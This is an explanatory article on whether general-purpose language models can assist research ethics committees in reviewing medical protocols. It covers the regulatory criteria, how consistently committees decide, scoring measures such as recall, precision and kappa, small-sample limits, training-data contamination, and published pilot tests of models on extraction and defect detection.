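# Can general-purpose language models review the ethics of medical research protocols?

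## What an ethics committee does and which parts a model is asked to do

In research ethics review, an independent committee examines a planned study on people before it begins. The researchers send the committee a protocol, which sets out the study's aim, design, participants, procedures, risks and safeguards, and they usually may not recruit anyone until the committee approves it. The committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain and many other countries. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have been testing whether large language models, AI systems that take in and produce text, can do part of the committee's work. The cheapest way to try this is with a general-purpose model, one used as its maker supplies it, with no further training on ethics review.

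The requirement for prior approval grew out of abuses. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials of physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners produced the Nuremberg Code, which became the prototype for many later codes. In the United States, the investigators of the Tuskegee syphilis study watched the disease run its course in poor, rural black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available, so as not to interrupt the project. Congress set up a national commission in 1974, and in 1979 the commission published its statement of principles, *The Belmont Report*. The report has three principles: respect for persons, which requires informed consent; beneficence, which requires an assessment of risks and benefits; and justice, which requires fair selection of participants.

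The principles are not legally binding by themselves. Research that American federal agencies conduct, support or regulate must follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), usually cited as 45 CFR 46. It requires a committee of at least five people with varied backgrounds, including at least one from a scientific field, one from outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in its review. The committee may invite outside specialists, but they cannot vote.

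Besides the protocol, the committee receives the consent form, which tells prospective participants what the study involves and records their agreement, and supporting papers such as recruitment notices, questionnaires and scientific evaluations. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) describes applications that lack key details or whole documents, contain discrepancies, and address participants in technical jargon. Applications often have such problems, which cause much of the delay that researchers complain about.

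### What the committee must be satisfied of

Section 46.111 of the American rules lists the conditions for approval, and a study has to meet every one that applies to it.

The American criteria begin with risk. Researchers must minimise it by using procedures consistent with sound design and, where possible, procedures that participants would undergo anyway for their own care. The remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to any benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge. The committee should consider only the risks that the research itself adds, and not the long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. An objection that a trial might one day encourage bad health policy therefore falls outside these criteria, even if it is sensible, whether a human or a machine raises it.

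Sound design is also an ethical matter, because a trial too badly planned to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, makes it a separate requirement. The current version, adopted in October 2024, calls for a rigorous design likely to produce reliable and valuable knowledge. It also permits research only where the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants.

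The Belmont Report acknowledges that weighing risks against benefits is difficult. It calls the usual talk of "balancing" them metaphorical and says that quantitative techniques will rarely be available. It instead asks reviewers to check the assumptions behind the research, distinguish the kind of harm from its probability and size, and compare the investigators' estimates with known facts or other studies. This procedure makes the judgement easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide whether the benefits justify the risks.

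Researchers must select participants equitably. The commission was concerned that researchers would keep turning to people on welfare, ethnic minorities or patients in institutions because they were at hand or easy to manipulate. The American rules require additional safeguards for participants who are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki adds that leaving vulnerable groups out of research can also harm them, and that researchers must weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion.

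The consent rules are the most detailed. The Code of Federal Regulations lists nine basic elements of information, including the purpose and duration of the study, its foreseeable risks, the alternatives to taking part, whom to contact, and a statement that participation is voluntary. Nine more apply where appropriate. The form must also open with a concise presentation of the key information, use language the participant can understand, and contain nothing that appears to waive a legal right. A reader can check the form for most of the listed elements, but it is harder to tell from the form whether a frightened patient would understand it or feel free to say no. The commission treated comprehension and voluntariness as parts of consent, alongside information.

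The remaining conditions concern privacy, data confidentiality and, where appropriate, a plan to monitor results as they come in so that the researchers notice harm early.

### Levels of review and possible outcomes

Not every study goes before the whole committee. Some low-risk research, such as an anonymous survey of adults, falls into one of eight exempt categories. The word "exempt" can mislead, because an institution may still want to check that a study qualifies. At UC San Diego, exempt studies must still be registered and checked by the research office, according to *Level of Review*, the university's guidance for its researchers.

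Expedited review is for studies that involve no more than minimal risk and only procedures on a federal list. Minimal risk means that the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The chairperson or one or more experienced members can review such a study without a meeting. "Expedited" does not refer to speed, as UC San Diego points out. Everything else goes to a meeting where a majority of members must be present, including at least one non-scientist, and approval needs a majority of those present. Committees sometimes assign similar studies to different levels of review.

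Under the federal rules, a committee can approve a protocol, require modifications, or disapprove it. An expedited reviewer can choose only the first two, because disapproval takes a full meeting. A committee that disapproves a protocol must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. In practice, a committee that cannot yet decide may also defer (or "table") the protocol. Under Grand Valley State University's *Criteria for Approval*, a request for information or changes that holds up approval must relate to one of the conditions in section 46.111, and any other remark goes to the researcher as advice. A letter with ten comments may therefore contain only two that must be resolved before approval.

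After approving a study that went to a full meeting, an American committee usually re-examines it at least once a year. However, WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) notes that a committee may have no involvement after its first review.

### What a general-purpose model is

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The program produces whole paragraphs by repeating this prediction, and a capable model can summarise a protocol or answer questions about it. Newer "reasoning" models generate intermediate steps before they answer, which tends to help on harder problems. All of these models can hallucinate, meaning they can produce a fluent statement that has no basis in the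 documents.

The simplest way to apply such a model to ethics review is to prompt it. The user supplies the protocol, perhaps with the text of section 46.111, and writes an instruction. Prompting does not change the model's weights.

With retrieval, software searches a library of documents, such as a committee's past letters and local rules, for the passages closest in meaning to the user's question, and gives them to the model along with the question. It finds them by converting the documents into numerical codes that reflect their meaning. The model's weights still do not change, but the user does not have to find the material by hand.

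Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples from one field, such as old protocols paired with the comments they received. A model adapted to ethics review by fine-tuning, access to a library of rules and past decisions, or both is a specialised system. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that committees should use such systems instead of off-the-shelf models.

### Three tasks that look like one

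*Chat-IRB?* proposes using models for pre-review screening, preliminary analysis, consistency checks and decision support. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects suggestions that include checking submissions for completeness, flagging breaches of guidelines, and writing a preliminary review with precedents and a risk-benefit assessment. Both papers leave the hard decisions to people. Participants at the annual meeting of Germany's medical ethics committees in Berlin on 12 November 2026 likewise agreed that AI can support review and administration while humans stay responsible for the outcome, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Under American law, an invited human expert has no vote, so a model's verdict can be at most advice to the members.

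A phrase like "preliminary review" obscures the fact that the model would do three different jobs. The first is extraction, which means reporting what the documents say. The second is finding what is ethically wrong or missing. The third is deciding whether to approve the protocol, request changes, defer the decision or refuse approval.

In an invented example, a diabetes clinic wants to test a new drug on 80 adults with type 2 diabetes. They will stop their usual tablets for twelve weeks, and half will take the new drug while the other half take a placebo (a dummy pill). The doctor leading the trial also treats these patients and will invite them at their regular appointments. Each participant will receive $600 after the final visit. The consent form lists nausea and bruising from blood tests as risks and states that participants may leave at any time without penalty.

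Extraction questions about this study have answers that anyone can check against a page. Examples are how long participants go without their usual tablets (twelve weeks), when they get the money (after the final visit), and whether the form includes a statement about leaving the study (it does). Finding these answers in a real application of a hundred pages is tedious, and it is harder if the protocol gives twelve weeks and the consent form sixteen, but the questions still have factual answers.

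Finding the problems is harder. The form omits the most obvious risk, that blood sugar may rise in people who stop their treatment, and does not mention the alternative of staying on the usual tablets. The papers do not set a blood sugar level at which the doctors would step in. Patients may find it awkward to refuse their own doctor. The papers include a statement that patients can leave without penalty, so a checklist would pass it, but someone who leaves in week ten forfeits the whole $600. Neither that statement nor the payment rule is false or improper alone, so the reviewer has to read them together to see the problem, and also has to notice that a risk is missing from the form.

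Suppose two reviewers agree on every item in that list. One would approve the study if the clinic adds the missing information to the form, pays for each visit as it happens, has someone other than the treating doctor seek consent, and sets a threshold for rescue treatment. The other asks why patients must stop their tablets when the clinic could give the new drug on top of them. This reviewer thinks the trial does not minimise risk and that the committee should defer it until the clinic justifies or changes the design. The two disagree about how much twelve weeks of worse blood sugar control should count against a cleaner answer about the drug.

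Success at one of these tasks therefore does not establish success at the next. A model that answers every extraction question correctly can locate and restate text, but it may still fail to identify the $600 as a problem. A model that lists every problem has not shown that it can tell which of them should hold up the study. Success at a later task does not establish success at the earlier ones either. A model could recommend changes to the diabetes trial, and so agree with the first reviewer, after detecting only that the form lacks a telephone number.

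A model can also seem good at finding problems by listing consent, privacy, risk and fairness, because these come up in nearly every study on people. Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025) give an early example in *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, descriptions of invented studies of no more than 100 words each and asked what ethical considerations applied. One study took blood samples from 50 people with dementia. Another gave 500 people with depression a long questionnaire and a brain scan. The two answers had eight headings each, seven of which were the same. The heading that appeared only for the depression study, on protecting participants' mental health, was apt. The heading that appeared only for the dementia study, on the use of a placebo, did not apply because the study tested no treatment.

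Mori and colleagues kept the descriptions short partly because the model could handle only about 2,000 words, too few for a real research plan. Later models can handle far more. The researchers tested only whether ChatGPT could find problems. They did not give it a protocol or consent form to extract information from, or ask it whether any of the studies should go ahead.

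## What to test a model against and how to score it

Testing a model on any of these tasks requires study documents and an answer key to score the model's output against. The key for extraction is easy to make because the answers are in the documents. For finding problems and making the decision, someone has to judge what the right answers are, and the obvious choice is an ethics committee. But committees often disagree with each other, so a model's score depends partly on whose judgement the tester used.

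### Real submissions, constructed cases and planted defects

The most realistic test material is a set of real submissions with the committee's replies. The documents are as long and untidy as those a model would handle in use, and they include sound and flawed studies in their natural proportions. However, they are hard to get. *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* examined the evidence that German committees receive before early drug trials. Asking randomly chosen centres was judged pointless, so the study relied on personal requests to six committee chairs, three of whom gave access.

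Committee letters are also hard to use as an answer key. Comments from Japanese committees range from structured assessments to a bare "no issues", according to *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, which tested ChatGPT on extraction. A decision can also rest on information outside the documents. British committees invite researchers to answer questions, and a good answer may settle a concern that a model with only the documents would be right to raise. So a final approval given after months of correspondence is a poor answer key for a model that saw the first draft.

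Constructed cases avoid the confidentiality problem. The tester writes a description of a study, and a panel of experts lists what is wrong with it or says what the decision should be. The tester can include rare kinds of study, publish everything, and let others repeat the test on newer models. The drawback is that a short description makes its problems easy to spot. If a hundred-word description mentions that the treating doctor recruits the patients, the reader can guess that this is a problem. Short descriptions can also hardly test whether a model notices omissions, because they leave out nearly everything. A model can notice the missing blood sugar risk in the diabetes trial only if it has the whole consent form. Success on constructed cases is useful evidence that a model recognises an ethical problem when it is plainly described, but reviewing a protocol takes a good deal more than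 that.

A planted defect is an ethical flaw that the tester writes into an otherwise sound protocol to see whether the reviewer finds it. The tester might delete the rule for stopping a trial early, move participants' whole payment to the last visit, or change twelve weeks to sixteen in the consent form only. Because the tester knows of at least one flaw, scoring doesn't require agreement on everything that is wrong with the study. The unaltered version serves as a control.

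A good recent example of the method comes from grant applications. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six real proposals to a British research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and devised 42 ways of damaging their budget, timeline, team competence, fit with the funding call, clarity or expected impact. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, then reviewed the damaged versions in three ways: reading the whole proposal at once, reading related sections in separate groups, or writing five reviews in different roles (such as cost analyst and ethics assessor) and then ranking and merging them. Three other models decided by majority vote whether each review had named the defect, or an obvious consequence of it, as a weakness. A review that mentioned the damaged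 feature approvingly counted as a miss.

The model found 21.2% of the defects. A clear find scored 1 and a partial one 0.5. The average detection score was 0.29 when the model read in sections and 0.17 in each of the other set-ups. The model was best at detecting a poor fit with the funding call (0.41) and worst at detecting problems with clarity (0.06), and it never noticed when the researchers removed the explanations of acronyms. Thorne and colleagues think it worked out the meaning from context when it should have objected. If models treat consent forms the same way, they will pass forms that patients cannot follow.

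The 21% figure is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger than one that runs on a single graphics processor. The six proposals came from one computer science department. Only two had won funding when the researchers ran the test, one had failed and three were awaiting a decision, so it is unclear how sound the originals were. The good result on fit with the call may also overstate the model's ability, because for those defects the researchers left the proposal alone and altered the funding call, a type of document the model had probably seen often in training. Some of the artificial defects, the acronym changes, lowered the average detection rate because the model never caught them. So it isn't obvious that the detection rates are upper bounds, as the paper describes them on the grounds that some defects were artificial.

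Planting defects in a protocol tests whether a model finds flaws that the tester thought of. It cannot show how many of the model's other objections are mistaken. For example, if the tester deletes the stopping rule and the model flags its absence along with nine other points, some of those nine may be real flaws in the original protocol.

### How far committees agree with each other

No validated measures exist of how well committees protect participants, according to OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), the report of a webinar held by the two American regulators of research on people. Harm to participants cannot serve as the measure, as Luke Gelinas, a senior committee chair at the review company Advarra, argued there, because people may be harmed in a well-reviewed study or unharmed in a badly reviewed one. Without an independent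 check on whether a committee's decision was right, testers score models against what committees say, so it matters how consistent committees are.

Between February 2004 and February 2005, three committees in one part of the English Midlands reviewed the same 18 real applications. Angell, Sutton and colleagues, in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, sent each application to one committee as usual and added it, unmarked, to the ordinary workload of the other two. All three committees reached the same decision on 11 of the 18. Ten of those decisions were "provisional", which asks for changes or more information and was by far the most common outcome overall. The committees agreed far less about refusals. Of the six applications that at least one committee refused, all three refused only one.

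Those 54 decisions leave very little room for a model to score better than a program that ignores the applications. A program that answered "provisional" every time would have matched 42 of them, or 78%. A program that gave the most common decision on each application, which is the best answer available, would have matched 46, or 85%, only about seven percentage points more.

Other exercises sent a single study to many committees. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses the minutes from two exercises run by the Health Research Authority, which coordinates the committees in England, and from a third reported in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and colleagues, 2016). In the third, researchers submitted a genuine trial to twelve committees without telling them that their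 reviews would be compared. The last column below gives the largest share of committees that any single answer could have matched.

| Study under review | Committees | Decisions | Best possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 60% |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who sleep beside their parents | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 75% |
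| Two blood transfusion practices in preterm infants | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 75% |

The committees that reviewed the herbal medicine and sleep box studies knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe think some of the decisions would have been different if the committees had spoken to the researchers. The transfusion decisions are more realistic because the committees could correspond with the team before deciding. Three committees refused the trial, all over opt-out consent, under which a baby joins the trial unless the parents object. The other nine accepted opt-out consent, although they reviewed the same documents in the same national system.

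Committees overlap even less in what they discuss. The minutes on herbal medicine contained 130 distinct themes, and only eight of them came up in more than half of the committees. On average, those eight made up 23% of the themes that a committee raised. The corresponding figures were 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for the transfusion trial. Trace and Kolstoe counted favourable and neutral remarks as well as objections, so their figures measure overlap in what committees discussed more than in what they criticised. Even so, one committee's letter is unlikely to be a complete list of problems. Committees also raise trivial points alongside serious ones. Twelve of the 20 committees commented on typing errors, formatting and titles in the sleep box information sheet, the same number that commented on how the researchers would recruit.

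Committees were no more consistent when the flaws were planted. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported sending three protocols to 32 American university committees, 22 of which took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the committees objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but did not consistently identify what was missing from them. Scoring only whether a reviewer objected to the consent form would therefore have shown good agreement, even though reviewers differed on the particular defects.

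Committees also differ over whether the same study needs full or expedited review. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality improvement study at 14 American sites. Twelve committees gave it expedited review and two took it to a full meeting. In a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, described in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, 24 of 31 American committees conducted a full review and seven an expedited one.

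Written rules can supply an answer key that does not depend on any committee's judgment, at least for the level of review. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) examined 313 protocols that ten committees at American veterans' hospitals had approved. It compared the level of review each protocol had received with the correct level according to the federal regulator's decision charts. The two agreed for 97.8% of the 140 protocols that went to a full meeting and 93.8% of the 113 that had expedited review, but for only 75% of the 60 that had been declared exempt. Ten of those 60 needed review, four of them by a full committee. A model that reproduced all the original classifications would score 100% against the committees' records, but it would exempt ten studies from a review that the law required.

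### Why a match with the committee is weak evidence

The exempt protocols illustrate a general problem with using committee records as the answer key. If a consent form leaves out a risk and the committee misses the omission, a model that also misses it is scored as a match, while a better model that notices it is marked as raising a false alarm.

Review committees probably often fail to discuss criteria that a protocol has not adequately addressed. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, recorded 104 protocol reviews at ten leading American medical centres between 2006 and 2009. They first read each application to see which federal approval criteria it had not adequately addressed, then checked whether the committee raised them. The comparison of risks with benefits needed discussion in 91 reviews, and the committee never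 mentioned it in 52 of them (57%). Committees passed over the fair selection of participants in 31 of 52 reviews and the monitoring of safety data in 32 of 59. They discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104. Training or scoring a model on such records would therefore reward it for concentrating on consent forms. Some members may have considered the missing criteria in private, outside the recorded meetings, but a letter based on the meeting would still omit them.

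A tester can reduce the problem by asking experts to judge every objection that is missing from the key, without telling them whether it came from a person or a model. Thorne and colleagues did part of this for two of their grant proposals. Most of the models' comments had no counterpart in the original expert reviews, yet experienced reviewers found them largely valid. Only about 2% of comments contradicted another reviewer. The models' comments focused on data protection and similar compliance matters, which the original reviewers had mostly covered with a general remark that the ethics section was adequate. Two competent reviewers seem to be able to produce very different lists without either being wrong.

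Disagreement over the decision is harder to fix. Angell and colleagues note that some of it may come from differences in moral judgement, which could be acceptable or even desirable, and some from carelessness or conflicting interests. The answer key should at least record the disagreement. If nine committees accept opt-out consent and three reject it, a tester who records only "approve" leaves out the split, which is the most informative fact about the case. If a panel of experts writes the key, they should judge each case separately before discussing it, and the tester should publish how often they differed.

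Some differences between committees come from the law. A brain injury study that went to 66 European committees faced varied procedures, and *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* attributes this mainly to national laws that had not been harmonised. A model that applies American rules to a Dutch protocol may reason well and still get the answer wrong, so the tester has to specify which rules apply. Some variation will remain, because committees also apply the same guidelines differently, as several studies covered by *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found.

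Disagreement between committees limits how much agreement we should expect from a model. If a quarter of committees would have decided a case the other way, even an ideal reviewer will often disagree with the committee chosen for the test. A model could exceed this limit by learning one committee's habits from its old letters. It would then predict that committee's decisions better, which is useful to researchers about to apply to it, but its ethical judgement might not be any better.

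A more sensible target is how often human reviewers agree with each other. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) uses this target for reviewing machine-learning papers. It measures how well an automated reviewer's verdicts match one conference's accept and reject decisions, then compares the result with how consistent human reviewers were in an experiment at another conference. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers. The problem is worse for ethics review, where the closest equivalent to the consistency experiment covers 18 applications from two decades ago.

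### Recall, precision and kappa

Recall is the share of the problems in the answer key that the model finds. Precision is the share of the problems it raises that are in the key. Suppose the key for the diabetes trial lists its five problems, including the missing blood sugar risk and the payment only at the end. If a model raises eight objections and four of them are in the key, its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/8, or 50%. Neither score is very informative alone, because a model can raise its recall by objecting to everything and its precision by mentioning only the problems it is most confident about.

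The tester must also decide what counts as finding a problem. If a patient who leaves in week ten forfeits $600, and the model writes only that payment might unduly influence participants, a strict marker would say it missed the problem, and recall would fall to 60%. Thorne and colleagues gave half marks in ambiguous cases, which is reasonable, but percentages from studies that use different marking rules are not comparable. Both measures also count a missing risk of death the same as a missing telephone number, unless the tester scores serious problems separately.

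The most natural score for decisions is the percentage of cases on which the model and the committee agree, but it can badly mislead because refusals are rare. The Israeli military's ethics committee rejected 19 of the 329 proposals it received between 2013 and 2015, according to *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*. A program that approved everything would have agreed with the committee about 94% of the time.

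In a hypothetical example, a committee refuses 20 of 200 protocols and approves the other 180. Model A approves all 200. Model B refuses 12 of the 20 that the committee refused and 18 of the 180 that it approved.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals shared with the committee | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Refusals of protocols the committee approved | 0 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Agreement | 180/200 = 90% | 174/200 = 87% |
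| Cohen's kappa | 0 | about 0.41 |
| Recall for refusals | 0% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Precision for refusals | undefined | 12/30 = 40% |

Model A wins on agreement and is useless. Cohen's kappa exposes this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them refuses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The committee approves 90% of protocols and Model A approves 100%, so they would agree on 0.9 × 1 = 90% of cases even if their verdicts were unrelated. Their observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Model B refuses 30 protocols, or 15%. By chance, it and the committee would both refuse 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5% of cases and both approve 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%, for a chance agreement of 78%. Their observed agreement is 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement.

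Model B's usefulness depends on how the committee uses it. It might be useful as a filter that marks 30 protocols for a closer look, provided that the members still read the other 170, which include eight studies that the committee refused. If its verdicts were final, it would block 18 studies that the committee thought acceptable.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case falls into one category. Two judges who both approve almost everything can agree on most cases and still get a low kappa, because chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Thorne and colleagues found that their annotators agreed 89.5% of the time on whether a comment was valid, but considered a kappa-type measure unsuitable because most of the comments were valid. Publishing the full table of counts solves this problem by letting readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

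Kappa for the three English committees was 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73, so their true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good. Recall and precision also depend on which committee's decisions are used as the answer key. The third committee refused five applications. The first refused two, only one of which was among those five, so against the first committee's decisions the third would have a recall of 50% and a precision of 20%. The second also refused two, both among the five, so against its decisions the third would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. The committees were human experts reviewing real applications under the same national guidance. A model that made the same decisions as the third committee would look mediocre at catching refusals if scored against the first and excellent if scored against the second.

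### What a handful of cases can prove

Some published tests of models on research ethics use seven or ten cases. A perfect score on so few is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model's true failure rate is f, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, known as a one-sided 95% bound:

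f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model succeeds on all seven of seven cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 35%. A model that fails on about a third of all cases would still get seven right in a row about one time in twenty. Ten successes in ten cases lower the bound to 26%. A tester needs 59 successes and no failures to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

How reliably a test measures an error rate depends on the number of cases in which the model could have made that error. The invented test above has 200 protocols, but recall is calculated only from the 20 that the committee refused. A recall of 12 out of 20 is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Committees refuse so few studies outright that even a large collection of ordinary submissions provides little evidence of a model's ability to spot the ones that should not go ahead. A tester can add more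 refused protocols, but precision will then look better than it would in ordinary use, where acceptable studies are far more common.

Repeating a test does not add cases. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different reviews. Running it ten times shows how consistent the model is on that document, but not how it would do on another. Someone who runs seven protocols ten times each and gets 70 correct answers might put 70 into the formula and report a failure rate of at most 4%. But protocols that are easy for the model stay easy on every run, so the bound for new protocols is still 35%.

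Thorne and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 observations, but these came from 42 defects, six proposals and three set-ups, with nearly ten runs for each combination. The researchers say that six proposals are too few for strong statistical claims. The repeated runs did show how unstable the scores were. When the model read the whole proposal at once, real differences between proposals accounted for about 14% of the variation in its scores, and most of the rest was variation between runs on the same text. The figure was about 50% when the model read in sections and 11% with the five characters. If a committee ran such a model once, the score would therefore largely reflect noise.

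Testers could set the number of cases before they start. In *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024) propose testing a health-care model through an equivalence trial against human experts, a method they have used in a large public health network. Researchers decide in advance how much worse than the experts the model may be, then calculate how many records they need to rule out a larger gap. To apply this method to ethics review, testers would have to state how many missed problems a committee would tolerate.

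### Cases the model may already have seen

A model's training text usually includes much of the public internet. If that text includes a test case and an expert's commentary on it, the model may repeat the commentary without analyzing the case. Researchers call this leakage or contamination. Famous cases are the most likely to be affected. Almost any model can explain what was wrong with the Tuskegee study, but this doesn't show whether it would object to a new protocol with the same fault.

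Published case collections carry the same risk. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* tested Gemini and DeepSeek in late 2025 on publicly available authorship disputes from the Committee on Publication Ethics. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether the models reasoned their way to the answers or had seen the cases in training.

Changing the names and wording is not a sufficient safeguard. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. Standard filters mostly look for matching strings of text, and none caught more than 6.5%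 of these items.

The researchers then trained models further on reworded copies of half of the questions in a reasoning test. At a realistic rate of about four such items in 10,000, scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on the other half, which the models had not seen in any form. At higher rates, the improvement mostly did not carry over to related tests, although the comparison tests were imperfect (Olmo 3 scored close to chance on one of them before the extra training). So a model trained on one collection of ethics cases might do well on new cases written in the same style but no better than before on a hospital's actual applications. Spiesberger and colleagues did not test ethics cases, and the size of the effect there is unknown.

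The safest test material is unpublished or newer than the model's training data. Thorne and colleagues used confidential proposals and ran the model on machines with no outside connection. But when the proposals are confidential, other researchers cannot check the answer key or run the same test on the next model. If the testers publish the cases to allow this, the cases may end up in the next model's training data.

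## Reading the protocol and checking the consent form

Using published material is less of a problem when testing extraction than when testing ethical judgement, because the user gives the model the document and the answers are in it. Japan's health ministry has published ten fictional research projects for training in ethics review. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, a pilot study from June 2025, used one of them to test two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The project was a mid-stage trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab in patients with advanced solid tumours who had no standard treatment left. The documents and prompts were in Japanese.

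### One protocol, eighty runs

The researchers wrote four prompts and saved each as a custom version of ChatGPT, without changing the model's weights. They used one to get the research objectives and background, and another to get the design, including the target patients, control group, blinding and sample size. They used the other two to get the risks and benefits to participants, first from the protocol and then from the consent form. They ran each prompt ten times on each model, in a new chat each time. A single assessor compared the outputs with the original text and rated them consistent, partially consistent (minor discrepancies that didn't change the meaning) or inconsistent.

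| Runs rated fully consistent | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and background | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Design | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Risks and benefits, from the protocol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Risks and benefits, from the consent form | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

All the other runs were partially consistent, so neither model got the objectives badly wrong. But the scores of 100% mean only that a model restated parts of one protocol or one consent form correctly ten times. The study's preprint, *Ethical review of clinical research with generative AI* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024), also describes the material as a mock protocol and its consent form. Repeated runs are not new cases, so the sample size is one. For one success in one case, the formula in the previous section gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. The researchers also did not compare the models'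 readings with a committee's.

The tasks were also easier than they sound. The prompts for risks and benefits named the sections to read (16.3.1 and 16.3.2 of the protocol, section 6 of the consent form), so the model did not have to find risks described elsewhere in the protocol. Given a prompt like this and the consent form of the invented diabetes trial, a model would list nausea and bruising every time. The assessor would give that answer ten out of ten even though the form omits the blood sugar risk.

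The pilot study rates both models as highly reproducible, but its definition of reproducibility is closer to a lenient measure of accuracy. A model qualified if at least eight of its ten outputs were consistent or partially consistent with the protocol. GPT-4 qualified on objectives and background although seven of its ten summaries were imperfect, and it would have qualified even if each of those seven had different faults.

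A second experiment did compare runs with one another. With the custom prompt, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs: closer follow-up care and more treatment options. The researchers also tried a plain prompt, telling the model that it was a committee reviewer and asking it to extract the benefits. With this prompt, it listed between three and eight benefits per run, with an average of 5.3.

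The researchers describe the custom prompt's output as more accurate and more consistent. It was more consistent, but the custom prompt also directed the model to two short sections, while the plain prompt left the model to search the whole protocol. Some of the plain prompt's extra items are not benefits. Protecting personal information is a duty owed to participants, and collecting clinical data mainly serves the researchers. Others, such as a lower financial burden, could be real benefits that the protocol mentions outside the two sections. The assessor had no list of every benefit claimed in the protocol, so the experiment cannot show which prompt was more complete. A committee might well want the claims from outside those sections too, since a promise of a better quality of life in the introduction may oversell the trial.

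ChatGPT made some small errors, such as sometimes shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". In Japanese drug names, BS marks a biosimilar, which is another manufacturer's close copy of a biological drug, so the shorter name can lead readers to the wrong product. ChatGPT also struggled with PDF files that had a complex structure or contained text stored as images. Converting them to Word and standardising the headings made the output much more stable, but someone has to do this for every application. Otherwise, the report may list an element as missing when the software failed to read the page.

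### Larger tests on trial protocols

Vowels and Cummins (2026) give a firmer result in *Kurate*. Their software uses several language-model agents, each of which extracts one kind of fact from a study's documents and links it to a passage of text. They tested it on 30 trial protocols not used in its development, and it matched the experts' labels on 221 of 242 facts (91%). In all 30 protocols, it correctly identified who could take part, the treatment, the comparison and the planned number of participants. This puts the upper bound on the failure rate for these facts at about 10%, which is decent evidence that a system built on current models can read the basic design of a trial.

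The software did less well at finding how the protocol defined the outcome (24 of 30) and who funded the study (17 of 28). The weakness on funding would matter to an ethics committee, because funding can create conflicts of interest. Vowels and Cummins also scored each fact only in protocols where the experts had marked it as present, so their test does not measure whether the software notices when a fact is missing.

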